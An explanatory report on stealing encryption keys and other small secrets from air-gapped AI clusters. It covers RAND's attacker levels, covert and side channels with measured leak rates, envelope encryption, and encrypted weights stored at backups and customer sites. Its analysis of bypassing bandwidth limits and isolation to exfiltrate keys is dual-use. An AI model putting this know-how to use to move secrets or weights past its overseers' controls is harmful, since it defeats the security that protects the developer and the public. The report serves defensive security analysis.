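# Leaking encryption keys and other small secrets from isolated AI infrastructure

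## What are the small secrets in an isolated AI cluster?

An isolated AI cluster is a group of computers that trains or runs AI models and has no network connection to systems outside a controlled perimeter. Organizations usually build one to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The weights of a leading model fill about a terabyte or more, so an intruder who can only get data out slowly needs a very long time to copy them. The cluster also holds much smaller secrets, including the encryption keys that protect the weights on disk (typically 32 bytes each), the passwords and access tokens of the people and programs working there, the private keys that sign software, and written information about how to train the model.

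### Weights, clusters and air gaps

A neural network produces its output by combining the input with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with some thirty experts about how to keep weights from being stolen. It focuses on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power (an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), the training data and the improvements in method. Running a stolen copy is cheap, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) by RAND's estimate. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND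 report, explains that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to drop its refusals.

RAND's report assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow, and that their size makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. RAND is much less hopeful about protecting a model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, because it is far less information, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. The report's scope excludes the protection of architecture, training data and source code.

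An air gap is the absence of any network link between a protected system and outside networks. At its highest security level, RAND asks for weights to be kept behind an air gap unless the model is in production use. It also asks for transfer rules strict enough that even authorised staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The production exception matters commercially because customers reach most models over the internet, and a fully disconnected machine cannot answer them. Isolation therefore suits training, research and storage better than a public service.

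No air gap seals a building completely, because staff bring in software updates and datasets and take out results, and the machines draw power and give off heat, sound and radio waves. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one of 38 attack methods.

### Covert channels and side channels

Without a network link, an attacker has to get information out some other way. One option is a covert channel, in which code inside the system deliberately sends data out over a path not meant for communication. For instance, the code might vary the machine's workload so that an instrument outside picks up the pattern in some physical quantity. The attacker has to break in first, because the sending program must be inside the system and able to read the secret. The attacker can then choose what to send.

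A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal from which an observer can infer secrets while the machine runs normally, so it requires no code inside the system. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA raises one number to the power of another, and in decryption the exponent is the private key. A simple implementation goes through the exponent bit by bit, squaring at every step and doing an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power consumption can tell which bits are 1. Nevo says this breaks the encryption within minutes. He describes the attack as old, and careful implementations now perform the same sequence of operations whatever the key.

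In his newer example, malicious software on a mobile phone listens through the microphone while the phone's owner types a password on a work computer, and it identifies the keys pressed from small differences in their sound. For the work computer, this leak is a side channel rather than a covert channel, because the malicious software runs only on the phone.

In both of Nevo's examples, the attacker steals a short secret. This is fairly typical of side channels, because machines use the same key and people type the same password repeatedly, so an observer can combine many noisy recordings of the same secret. Experts disagree about how well such attacks work against a well-defended site, and RAND names side channels as one of the subjects on which its experts disagreed most.

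### Why a short key can protect a large file

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which is useless to anyone without the key. Ciphertext is about as long as the original, so a terabyte of weights becomes about a terabyte of ciphertext. Cryptographers design their methods to stay secure even if the attacker has the ciphertext and knows exactly how the method works, so secrecy depends only on the key. AES-256, a standard cipher for stored data, uses a 256-bit key, which has 2^256 (roughly 10^77) possible values. An attacker testing a trillion keys per second would need around 10^57 years on average to find the right one. An organisation can therefore keep ciphertext on ordinary disks, or even publish it, as long as the key stays secret.

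The same arithmetic makes a partial leak dangerous. If an attacker has 200 of the 256 bits, the missing 56 leave about 7 × 10^16 possibilities, and the machine that tests a trillion keys per second can try them all in 20 hours.

Model weights are often protected by more than one key. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key so that it can be stored or moved. Either key is useful only to someone who can also obtain the matching ciphertext.

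### The sizes compared

The table below uses an example model with 10^12 parameters (individual weights) stored at 8 bits each, which comes to 1 TB, or 8 × 10^12 bits. An access token is a string that a program presents to show that it has permission to use a service. A signing key is a private key used to prove the origin of code, messages or login tokens.

| Asset | Form assumed | Size in bits | Weights are larger by a factor of |
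|---|---|---:|---:|
| Password | 12 characters of plain text | 96 | 83 billion |
| AES-256 key | The key alone | 256 | 31 billion |
| Access token | Random string of 32 bytes | 256 | 31 billion |
| Signing key | Elliptic-curve private key | 256 | 31 billion |
| One-sentence insight | 150 characters of plain text | 1,200 | 6.7 billion |
| RSA-4096 private key | Private exponent alone | 4,096 | 2 billion |
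| Training recipe | 10 KB of plain text | 80,000 | 100 million |
| Source tree | 50,000 lines of 40 characters | 16 million | 500,000 |
| Weights | 10^12 parameters at 8 bits | 8 trillion | 1 |

The AES key has 256 bits by definition, but some of the other figures are less firm. An RSA-4096 private key normally takes up a file of about 19,000 bits, because software stores several precomputed values with it. A thief needs only 2,048 of those bits. The key derives from two secret prime numbers of that length whose product is public, so either prime is enough to calculate the other and then the rest of the key. Some access tokens contain a signed description of the user and their permissions, and these can run to a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits.

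The text entries are illustrative, and ordinary compression would make them several times smaller. The source tree is the roughest guess in the table. It is based on *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), whose examples range from a trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. A large developer's entire codebase could easily be a hundred times bigger than the table assumes, but it would still be only 0.02% of the size of the weights.

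Published models offer a check on the bottom row. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Ergo is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them, so its size is public. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists three versions:

- 2.22 TB at 16 bits per parameter
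- 1.17 TB at 8 bits
- 626 GB at 4 bits

The table's rule of one byte per parameter gives 1.1 TB for the middle version, about 6% below the actual size. Part of the difference comes from the extra scaling factor that the 8-bit format stores for each small block of numbers.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. The software developer Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its download at 958.52 GB. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a 4-bit format (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 TB, or about four and a half bits per parameter. A terabyte is thus a fair round number for a large model of 2026, though some will be two or three times bigger.

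A thief would presumably take the smallest version that still works well. For Ergo, that is the 4-bit version, which is 626 GB instead of 2.22 TB but still about 20 billion times larger than an AES-256 key.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The importance of a small leak depends partly on who can cause it. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, which much of the later work on AI security uses and whose definitions Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. OC1 is roughly one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money but start with access. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state agencies, comparable to 100 specialists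 working for a year with $10 million. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories, so a system at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 attack. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

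Limits on outgoing data appear at the upper end of this scale. For SL4, RAND lists hardware that caps the output rate, and for SL5, a completely isolated network. These measures therefore have to stop state agencies, which are also the attackers most likely to have the patience and equipment to use a slow physical channel.

### What a limit on bandwidth protects

A channel that carries R bits per second takes S/R seconds to leak a secret of S bits, so a limit on outgoing bandwidth protects each asset in proportion to its size. At any bandwidth, the weights in the table take 31 billion times as long to leak as the AES key.

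A bandwidth limit protects large assets better than small ones, but an asset's value does not depend on its size. To someone who already has the encrypted weights, the 256-bit key is worth as much as the terabyte of data it decrypts. A password's value depends on the account it opens, not on its length. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between how valuable a training insight is and how easy it is to defend. If this is right, a cluster can be very well protected against the theft of its weights as a file while its bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect the secrets that would let someone obtain the same weights or train a new model of similar quality.

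The first half of the argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute. The second half needs more care, because most small secrets are valuable only in combination with something else. An encryption key is useful only to someone who also has the ciphertext, and a password for an air-gapped machine is of little use to someone who can't reach the machine. Using a stolen training recipe takes computing power and engineers, whereas using stolen weights takes only some skill and hardware to run them on. Owners also have different options after a theft. An administrator who notices in time can replace a password or a signing key, but no one can take back a training recipe once a competitor has read it. Replacing a data key doesn't protect ciphertext that the attacker has already copied.

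The experts RAND consulted disagreed about rate limits even for weights, the asset best suited to them. Some thought that capping the output of systems with access to the weights was an extremely useful safeguard that would interfere little with legitimate work, while others considered it ineffective and very harmful to that work. The case for rate limits is weaker for a 32-byte key, since any output large enough to be useful to the cluster's owner is also large enough to contain the key.

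## How long does it take to leak a small secret?

Size divided by bit rate gives only the shortest possible leak time. Real leaks take longer, for two reasons. The sender has to transmit extra bits so that the receiver can find the start of the message and correct errors. The channel may also work for only part of the day, for example while someone with a receiver is close by. A fuller estimate is:

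time = (message bits × coding overhead) / (bit rate × share of time the channel works)

With a coding overhead of 3, the sender transmits three bits for every bit of the message. A share of 1% means the channel works for about 14 minutes a day. The table applies the formula to the 256-bit key, the 10 KB training recipe and the 1 TB of weights. The rows marked "poor" combine threefold overhead with a channel that works 1% of the time, so each transfer takes 300 times as long.

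| Secret | Conditions | 1 bit/s | 10 bit/s | 1,000 bit/s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Key | Perfect | 256 s | 26 s | 0.26 s |
| Key | Poor | 21 hours | 2.1 hours | 77 s |
| Recipe | Perfect | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 s |
| Recipe | Poor | 278 days | 28 days | 6.7 hours |
| Weights | Perfect | 250,000 years | 25,000 years | 250 years |
| Weights | Poor | 76 million years | 7.6 million years | 76,000 years |

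The key leaks within a day in every case. The recipe takes from 80 seconds to nine months. To leak the weights in a year, a channel would need to carry about 250,000 bit/s with no overhead or interruptions.

The "poor" figures are averages. If the channel opens for one 14-minute window a day, the attacker spends nearly all the time waiting for it to open. At 1,000 bit/s, the tripled key then gets out in the first second.

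### Rates that researchers have measured

Researchers have built covert channels from many kinds of physical signal. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) uses the radio waves that a computer's memory gives off when a program reads and writes it. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) uses low-frequency radio waves from the power supply, and *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and Elovici, 2018) uses the magnetic field around the wires that feed the processor. MagWhisper, the system described in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026), does something similar with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in an AI cluster.

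| Channel | Figures from | Receiver | Rate and distance | Time for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| RAMBO, slow | Guri | Software-defined radio | 100 bit/s at 7 m | 2.6 s |
| RAMBO, fast | Guri | Software-defined radio | 1,000 bit/s at 3 m | 0.26 s |
| COVID-bit | Guri | Phone or laptop with a $1 antenna | Up to 1,000 bit/s, up to about 2 m | 0.26 s |
| ODINI | Xiao and colleagues | Laboratory magnetometer | 10 bit/s at 0.2 m | 26 s |
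| MagWhisper, magnetic | Xiao and colleagues | $3 magnetic sensor | 133 bit/s at 0.1 m | 1.9 s |
| MagWhisper, radio | Xiao and colleagues | Software-defined radio with a directional antenna | 133 bit/s at 14 m | 1.9 s |

The RAMBO figures come from three desktop PCs. At 100 bit/s, Guri measured no errors at any distance up to 7 m. At 1,000 bit/s, the signal reached only 3 m, where 2–4% of the bits were wrong. Above 5,000 bit/s, the error rate was mostly over 5%. Faster transmission shortens the range because the receiver has less time to distinguish each bit from the noise.

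The COVID-bit entry needs more caution because Guri measured the top rate and the longest distance separately. Guri notes that the usable rate falls with distance, so the test doesn't establish 1,000 bit/s at 2 m. Two of the three workstations still produced a clear signal at 2 m, but the signal from the third had almost disappeared at 60 cm.

A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, stops some of these channels. Guri found that copper shielding effectively blocked the RAMBO signal. Slowly changing magnetic fields are much harder to block. The ODINI channel works below 50 Hz, where, by the paper's calculations, metal walls up to 3 mm thick weaken the field by at most 5 decibels, leaving more than half its strength. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey, notes that a nearby smartphone can receive such magnetic signals. Their range is limited because the field weakens with the cube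 of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of its strength.

MagWhisper is the test closest to an AI cluster, although its three GPUs were consumer graphics cards. At rates above 130 bit/s, between 1.2% and 3% of the bits arrived wrong, depending on the card. Xiao and colleagues also tried two complete thefts, sending 512 bytes of personal information and 256 bytes of a private key once from a computer inside a Faraday cage and once through a 25 cm concrete wall. At 72 bit/s, the error rate was 0.9% from the cage and 2.7% through the wall. Error correction cut the rate to 41 bit/s, and the received text then matched the original exactly. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about six seconds to send. The 14 m result in the table applies only to a computer without shielding.

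None of these rates is an upper limit. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, describes its channel as the fastest electromagnetic covert channel in the world. Even a slow channel can leak a key. In a later extension of that work, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022) mention an earlier channel that ran at 8 bits an hour, which would leak a 256-bit key in 32 hours. The weights, however, can be stolen only if the best available channel is fast enough.

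Guri (2018), in *BeatCoin*, compared the channels known at the time by a single measure, the time needed to steal a 256-bit key from a cryptocurrency wallet on an offline computer. Some of his estimates were:

- less than 0.01 seconds by USB stick
- 1 to 20 seconds by ultrasound from the computer's loudspeakers
- 30 to 300 seconds through the power lines
- 1,000 to 2,000 seconds by varying the noise of the cooling fans

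The slowest of these channels takes about half an hour. The fastest is an ordinary one, available to an attacker wherever staff carry storage devices out of the protected area.

### How much overhead is realistic?

Published leak times usually leave out the coding overhead. Guri gives 0.256 seconds for a 256-bit key at 1,000 bit/s, which is the key size divided by the rate. His message format adds 16 bits of synchronization and error checking to every 32 bits of data, so the key would actually take 0.38 seconds, 1.5 times as long. The error correction in MagWhisper multiplies the number of bits sent by 1.75.

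Threefold overhead is therefore a cautious assumption for the channels in the table. It corresponds to the simplest form of error correction, in which the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value. If 1% of bits arrive wrong, a 256-bit key has about an 8% chance of arriving intact when each bit is sent once, and a 93% chance when each is sent three times.

### From a desk to a data centre

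Each of these tests used a single transmitting machine, usually a desktop PC. An AI data centre has thousands of machines in metal racks, all drawing large and changing amounts of power. Xiao and colleagues had to filter out magnetic noise from the other components of one computer, and nobody tried to pick out one machine among hundreds of similar ones. Yu, Fu and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work on radio waves from computer memory. They argue that its ideal radio surroundings and fixed layouts make the attack less convincing for real sites.

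The evidence is mixed on whether other work on the same machine disrupts the signal. When Guri ran a word processor, file copying, video and heavy calculations alongside COVID-bit, he saw no loss of signal on a high-end workstation and a modest loss on a laptop. In the RAMBO tests, errors stayed below 1% when the sender ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), but Guri warns that heavy activity elsewhere on the same hardware might interrupt the signal. None of these tests covers AI training, where the accelerators are busy nearly all the time.

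Some differences would help the attacker. In the *ODINI* tests, a server with 12 processor cores produced a stronger field than a desktop or a laptop, and its field rose from 0.05 to 0.9 millitesla as more cores were used. Data-centre accelerators draw more power than the consumer cards in the MagWhisper tests, so their fields are probably stronger too. Stronger fields seem unlikely to make up for the noise and the distance, but no published measurement confirms this.

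Suppose that conditions in a data centre cut the rate to one bit every 100 seconds, which is 10,000 times slower than RAMBO at its slower setting. With the same threefold overhead and 1% share of time, the formula gives 89 days to leak the key and 76 years to leak the recipe. Doubts about whether laboratory results carry over to data centres are therefore a good reason to worry less about the recipe, but a weak reason to worry less about a key that stays in use for a year.

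### Code inside and a receiver in range

A covert channel's bit rate also doesn't include the work an attacker must do before sending anything. The attacker first has to get a sending program into the cluster, and Guri lists infected USB sticks, insiders and tampered hardware or software updates as ways to do this. Sending requires little privilege, since the programs in the COVID-bit, ODINI and MagWhisper tests all ran with an ordinary user's permissions. Reading the secret is usually harder, because an ordinary program can't normally see a key that another program or a separate security device holds. The attacker may therefore have to break through further defences to get the key.

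The second precondition is a receiver within range, which for the channels in the table means between 10 cm and 14 m. According to Guri, this can be a phone that an employee or visitor carries near the infected computer, or a small device that the attacker hides nearby, perhaps by tampering with equipment before delivery. A receiver hidden inside the perimeter must then pass the secret on or store it until someone collects it. A site that bans phones and keeps visitors 20 m from the machines would keep receivers outside the demonstrated range of every channel in the table, unless the attacker has planted one nearby.

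These channels are one-way, so the sender gets no confirmation that the message arrived. A sender that doesn't know when the receiver is present has to keep repeating the message, and each repetition gives the defenders another chance to notice it.

Leaking a short secret is easier to hide. In the MagWhisper tests, the sending program could reduce its GPU use to as little as 5%, and the data rate fell roughly in proportion. At 5%, a rate of 133 bit/s drops to about 7 bit/s, but sending a 256-bit key still takes less than 40 seconds.

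### Why capacity misjudges short messages

Security engineers traditionally rated a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over the long run. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued that capacity is not enough when the secret is short. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory on systems that handle several levels of classified information, and held that designers can never entirely remove covert channels from such systems, partly because useful features such as confirming that a message has arrived create new ones.

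Their main example is a channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, so n bits take 2^n − 1 units. The capacity is the limit of n / (2^n − 1) as n grows, which is zero. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message in 15 units without error. A 256-bit encryption key would be safe from this particular channel, since leaking it would take about 10^77 units.

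In another of their examples, which is closer to the case of a key, a channel delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, because a single burst at the start adds nothing to an average over an endless period. If the burst were 256 bits long, this zero-capacity channel would leak a complete AES-256 key.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. The owner of a system decides how long a message must be for its loss to matter, and how quickly and accurately it would have to leak. A channel is acceptable only if it can't deliver a message of that length within that time at that accuracy. Moskowitz and Kang left the values to the designer and suggested making them stricter for more sensitive secrets.

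For an AI cluster, the criterion gives very different limits for different assets. To keep a 256-bit key safe for a year, the channel must carry less than one bit every 34 hours. Protecting the weights for the same period allows about 250,000 bits per second. A capacity of 1 bit/s is therefore far below the limit for the weights but more than 100,000 times too high for the key.

### Part of a key can be enough

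The accuracy condition matters because an attacker may not need the whole message. Suppose the attacker receives 176 bits of an AES-256 key and knows which ones are missing. The 80 missing bits leave about 10^24 (2^80) possible keys. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would take about 38,000 years to try them all, and a million such machines would take two weeks. Each additional known bit halves the number of keys to test, so with 216 known bits a single machine would finish in about a second. The attacker also needs some of the ciphertext to check which key decrypts it properly.

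An attacker who controls the sending program has little reason to stop at 176 bits, because at 1 bit/s the last 80 bits take only 80 seconds to send, far less time than 2^80 guesses would take. Partial recovery matters mainly when something interrupts the transmission or noise corrupts it. If 2% of the bits arrive wrong, a 256-bit key contains about five errors. There are about 9 billion ways to change up to five bits of the key, and the same machine can test them all in a hundredth of a second. Ten errors leave about 3 × 10^17 combinations, which take three to four days to test. Guri measured error rates between 2% and 4% for RAMBO at 1,000 bit/s and 3 m, which correspond to about five to ten errors in a 256-bit key. An attacker with a fast enough machine could therefore do without error correction.

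An attacker can rebuild an RSA key with more of its bits missing than an AES key. The two RSA primes and the precomputed values stored with them depend on one another, so a known bit in one number restricts the possible bits in the others. *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits* (Heninger and Shacham, 2009) showed that about 27% of the bits, at random positions, are enough to rebuild the key efficiently if the public exponent is small, as it usually is. An AES key has no such redundancy, so every missing bit doubles the search.

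The result is most relevant to accidental or damaged copies, such as memory contents that have started to fade after the chip lost power. It adds little to a deliberate leak, because a program that can choose what to send needs only one of the key's two primes. For an RSA-4096 key, one prime is 2,048 bits, while 27% of the roughly 12,000 bits of stored values that Heninger and Shacham use is about 3,300 bits.

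### Reading a key without any code inside

For a side channel, the time depends on how many uses of the key the attacker must record before the pattern stands out from the noise. The formula is different because nobody is sending a message at a chosen rate.

In 2017 the Dutch security company Fox-IT and the testing laboratory Riscure showed that this could work from a distance against AES-256. Craig Ramsay, who did the research, summarises it in *TEMPEST attacks against AES*. The equipment cost less than €200 and fitted in a jacket pocket. It recovered the key in 50 seconds from 30 cm and five minutes from 1 m.

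*Stealing AES-256 keys in seconds using €200 of off-the-shelf components* (Paganini, 2017) explains that the attack guesses the key one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, and the attacker picks the one that best fits the recorded signal. The 32 bytes of the key therefore take at most 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256.

The conditions were favourable. The target was a small chip with an ARM Cortex-M3 processor, a type used in simple embedded devices. According to *Using an RTL-SDR and TEMPEST to attack AES*, the 1 m result came from an anechoic chamber, a room built to keep out interference and absorb reflections. Ramsay calls 30 cm the distance for realistic conditions, but Hackaday's *tempest in a software defined radio* (2017) reports that the team used improvised shielding for that test too. *Far-field Correlation Electromagnetic Analysis attacks against AES in real world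 applications* notes that attacks of this kind on AES usually require contact with the chip or wires attached to the device. Even 30 cm was therefore an advance, though still far short of reading a server across a room.

Researchers have also recovered keys from ordinary laptops. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2014) describes extracting 4,096-bit RSA keys within an hour from the faint sounds that laptops made while decrypting, using a mobile phone next to the computer or a more sensitive microphone 4 m away. Measuring radio emissions was faster. *TEMPEST Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes a paper in which researchers extracted RSA and ElGamal keys from 50 cm away after measuring for a few seconds. *Practical TEMPEST Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2016) describes a similar attack on elliptic-curve cryptography with about $3,000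 of equipment.

In both the acoustic attack and the 2016 attack, the researchers had the laptop decrypt messages they had prepared. This is realistic for a laptop that automatically decrypts incoming email. An isolated cluster doesn't accept messages from strangers, so an attacker would need another way to send it data. An attacker who has one may already be able to run code inside the cluster.

How often the cluster uses a key also affects the risk. AES processes data in blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting 1 TB of weights once uses the data key about 62 billion times, which gives an observer many recordings to combine. A wrapping key decrypts only a 32-byte data key, so it processes a few blocks each time. The data key is therefore more exposed, at least while the weights are loading. However, server processors usually run AES in dedicated circuits, which are generally harder to read this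 way than software on a small chip. None of these experiments attacked a machine in a working data centre.

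## When does a leaked decryption key give away the weights?

A decryption key gives away the weights only if the attacker also has a file that the key can decrypt. The covert channels of an isolated cluster are far too slow to carry that file out, so the attacker has to get it from somewhere else. That may be possible, because encrypted copies leave the cluster for ordinary reasons such as backup and delivery to customers.

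### How two keys protect one file

Owners of large files usually encrypt them in two layers, a method known as envelope encryption. For the 1 TB example model, it works like this:

1. A program generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The program sends the data key to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without handing them out. The HSM encrypts the data key with a wrapping key and returns the result. With the standard AES method for wrapping keys, the wrapped data key is 320 bits long.
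3. The program saves the wrapped data key next to the ciphertext and erases the plain data key.
4. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the wrapped data key back to the HSM. The HSM checks that the machine has permission and returns the plain data key, and the machine then decrypts the weights itself.

A cloud key service does the same job over a network. In both cases the wrapping key stays inside the device or service, but the data key has to leave, because a small security device would take far too long to decrypt a terabyte.

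NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version of step 4 for machines that the model's owner doesn't control. It relies on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The machine must first produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software running on it. A checking service compares the attestation with a list of approved values. If they match, a key broker fetches the data key from a key service and sends it into the protected memory, where the program that runs the model receives it unencrypted. The model's developer encrypts the files and sets the conditions for releasing the key, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

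None of these items is enough by itself to read the weights:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext | The data key |
| Data key | Ciphertext encrypted with that key |
| Wrapped data key | The wrapping key and the ciphertext |
| Wrapping key | The wrapped data key and the ciphertext |
| Permission to use the HSM | The wrapped data key and the ciphertext |

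A leaked wrapping key can do more damage than a leaked data key, because one wrapping key often protects the data keys of many files. An attacker who has it can decrypt any of those files if they can also get the file's ciphertext and wrapped data key, which are normally kept together. A wrapping key is hard to extract from a well-built HSM, so a malicious program inside the cluster would more likely target the data key, which has to be in some machine's memory every time the weights load.

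A thief who decrypts the file also needs the model's architecture to run it. RAND thinks the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, but Nevo, in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, says this isn't always fully possible. The thief has less trouble with a model delivered to a customer, because the software that runs it must be delivered too. Fortanix, which sells key-management software, packs the encrypted model into a complete virtual machine image.

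### The two-part condition

The attacker needs both the ciphertext and the matching key, so the chance of losing the weights in this way is:

P(theft by this route) = P(ciphertext) × P(key given ciphertext)

P(ciphertext) is the chance that an attacker gets a copy of the encrypted weights. P(key given ciphertext) is the chance that an attacker who has the copy also gets the key. The second probability is usually higher than a random attacker's chance of getting the key, because someone who has stolen a terabyte of ciphertext has a strong reason to look for the key, and an agency that can break into a data centre can probably also bribe an administrator. An owner who multiplies the two risks as if they were unrelated will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that the weights leak.

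P(ciphertext), the chance that an attacker obtains the encrypted weights, grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten sites each hold one encrypted copy, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing it to an attacker. If the sites fail independently, the chance that at least one copy is stolen within a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Nevo makes the same kind of calculation for staff with full access to the weights. If a chief executive has 50 such employees and is 98% sure that any given one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are is 0.98^50, or a little over a third.

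The table starts from that figure. All its probabilities are invented and show only how the formula behaves.

| Situation (invented numbers) | P(ciphertext) | P(key given ciphertext) | P(theft by this route) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker has no program inside the cluster | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacker has a program inside the cluster | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Ciphertext already copied, no program inside | 100% | 1% | 1% |
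| Ciphertext already copied, program inside | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| No ciphertext within reach | 0% | Any | 0% |

Once the attacker has the ciphertext, P(ciphertext) is 1 and the weights are only as safe as the key. In the example, the copying alone multiplies the risk by ten. The owner may not notice the change, because the attacker can't read or use the stolen copy until the key leaks.

The risk also accumulates over time. If a key has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within ten years is about 10%. Using the key at several sites raises the risk further, because P(key given ciphertext) must include the chance of a leak from every machine that ever receives the key. A developer who sends the same encrypted file and data key to ten customers depends on the security of the weakest of the ten, however well the original cluster protects the key.

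### Where encrypted weights sit outside the cluster

An air gap slows down copying only for data behind it. Over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy, and it fits on a portable drive. Encrypted weights may be outside the cluster in several places:

- Backups. An owner who kept the only copy in one building could lose the whole cost of training in a fire, so at least one backup has to be somewhere else.
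- Transfer media. Nevo says that USB sticks are the most common way to move data in and out of air-gapped networks, including trained models. A stick or drive can get lost, and an owner may forget to wipe it afterwards.
- Cloud storage. A developer who trains in an isolated cluster but serves customers from a commercial cloud has to put the weights there.
- Inference sites, the data centres that run the finished model for users. A popular model needs many of them, and each keeps a copy nearby so that machines can load it quickly.
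- Customers' premises, where the customer or a hosting company has physical control of the disks.

Customers' premises are the newest of these places for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Banks and government agencies often can't send sensitive data to an outside service, so developers have begun to deliver models to the customers' own machines. NVIDIA published a design for this, last updated in June 2026, in which the developer delivers the model "fully encrypted" and the customer's machine can read it only after attestation. The design assumes that the customer, who owns the machines, may try to steal the model. The customer has the ciphertext from the first day, so P(ciphertext) is 1 for the customer and for anyone who breaks into the customer's storage.

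Google has publicly gone furthest in putting its models in customers' own data centres, through a product called Google Distributed Cloud that runs Gemini, its main family of models. SC Media lists three Singapore government bodies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI among the early users. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version on hardware that Google supplies and a connected version on the customer's own hardware. For one connected product, Google Cloud specifies a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, on which a Google technician installs Gemini 2.5 Flash. The server has to stay in contact with Google, and the virtual machines that run the model shut down if it loses contact for more than 30 minutes. This stops a customer from running the model offline on that server, but it has no effect on a copy of the server's disks.

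In April 2026 the hosting company Cirrascale announced a related product, which would supply Gemini on a single server that customers can disconnect from the internet. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model is stored only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He also said that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, after which the machine must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. If no disk ever held the weights, someone who stole the server would have no ciphertext to decrypt.

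This can't be the whole arrangement, though. Driggers said Cirrascale replaces the server to deliver each new model version to customers who never allow an outside connection. A server can't keep weights in volatile memory while it is unplugged, so the new version must arrive in some stored form, presumably encrypted. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* promises protection for the weights "in use", which covers the running model but doesn't specify how the disks protect the stored one.

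Government laboratories have received closed models too. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The passage doesn't mention encryption. Someone who stole a briefcase would also have needed a key if the drives were encrypted; otherwise, the locks and guards were the only protection in transit.

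Smaller developers use similar methods. Fortanix says its system encrypts weights "at the source" so that developers can deliver models to customers who insist on running them locally. It quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes speech models. Fortanix is selling the product and does not say how many deliveries have been made.

There is good public evidence that closed models now run on other organisations' premises, but less about how their developers encrypt the stored copies. Confidential computing would make little sense without encrypted storage, since a customer could read the weights from the disk. Most of these deliveries therefore probably include an encrypted copy of the weights, even where the supplier doesn't describe it.

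### Copying first and getting the key later

An attacker can get the encrypted weights and the key years apart and in either order. They could copy the ciphertext in 2026 and get the key in 2029, or get the key first and wait to obtain a drive that holds the ciphertext. Intelligence agencies have long recorded encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

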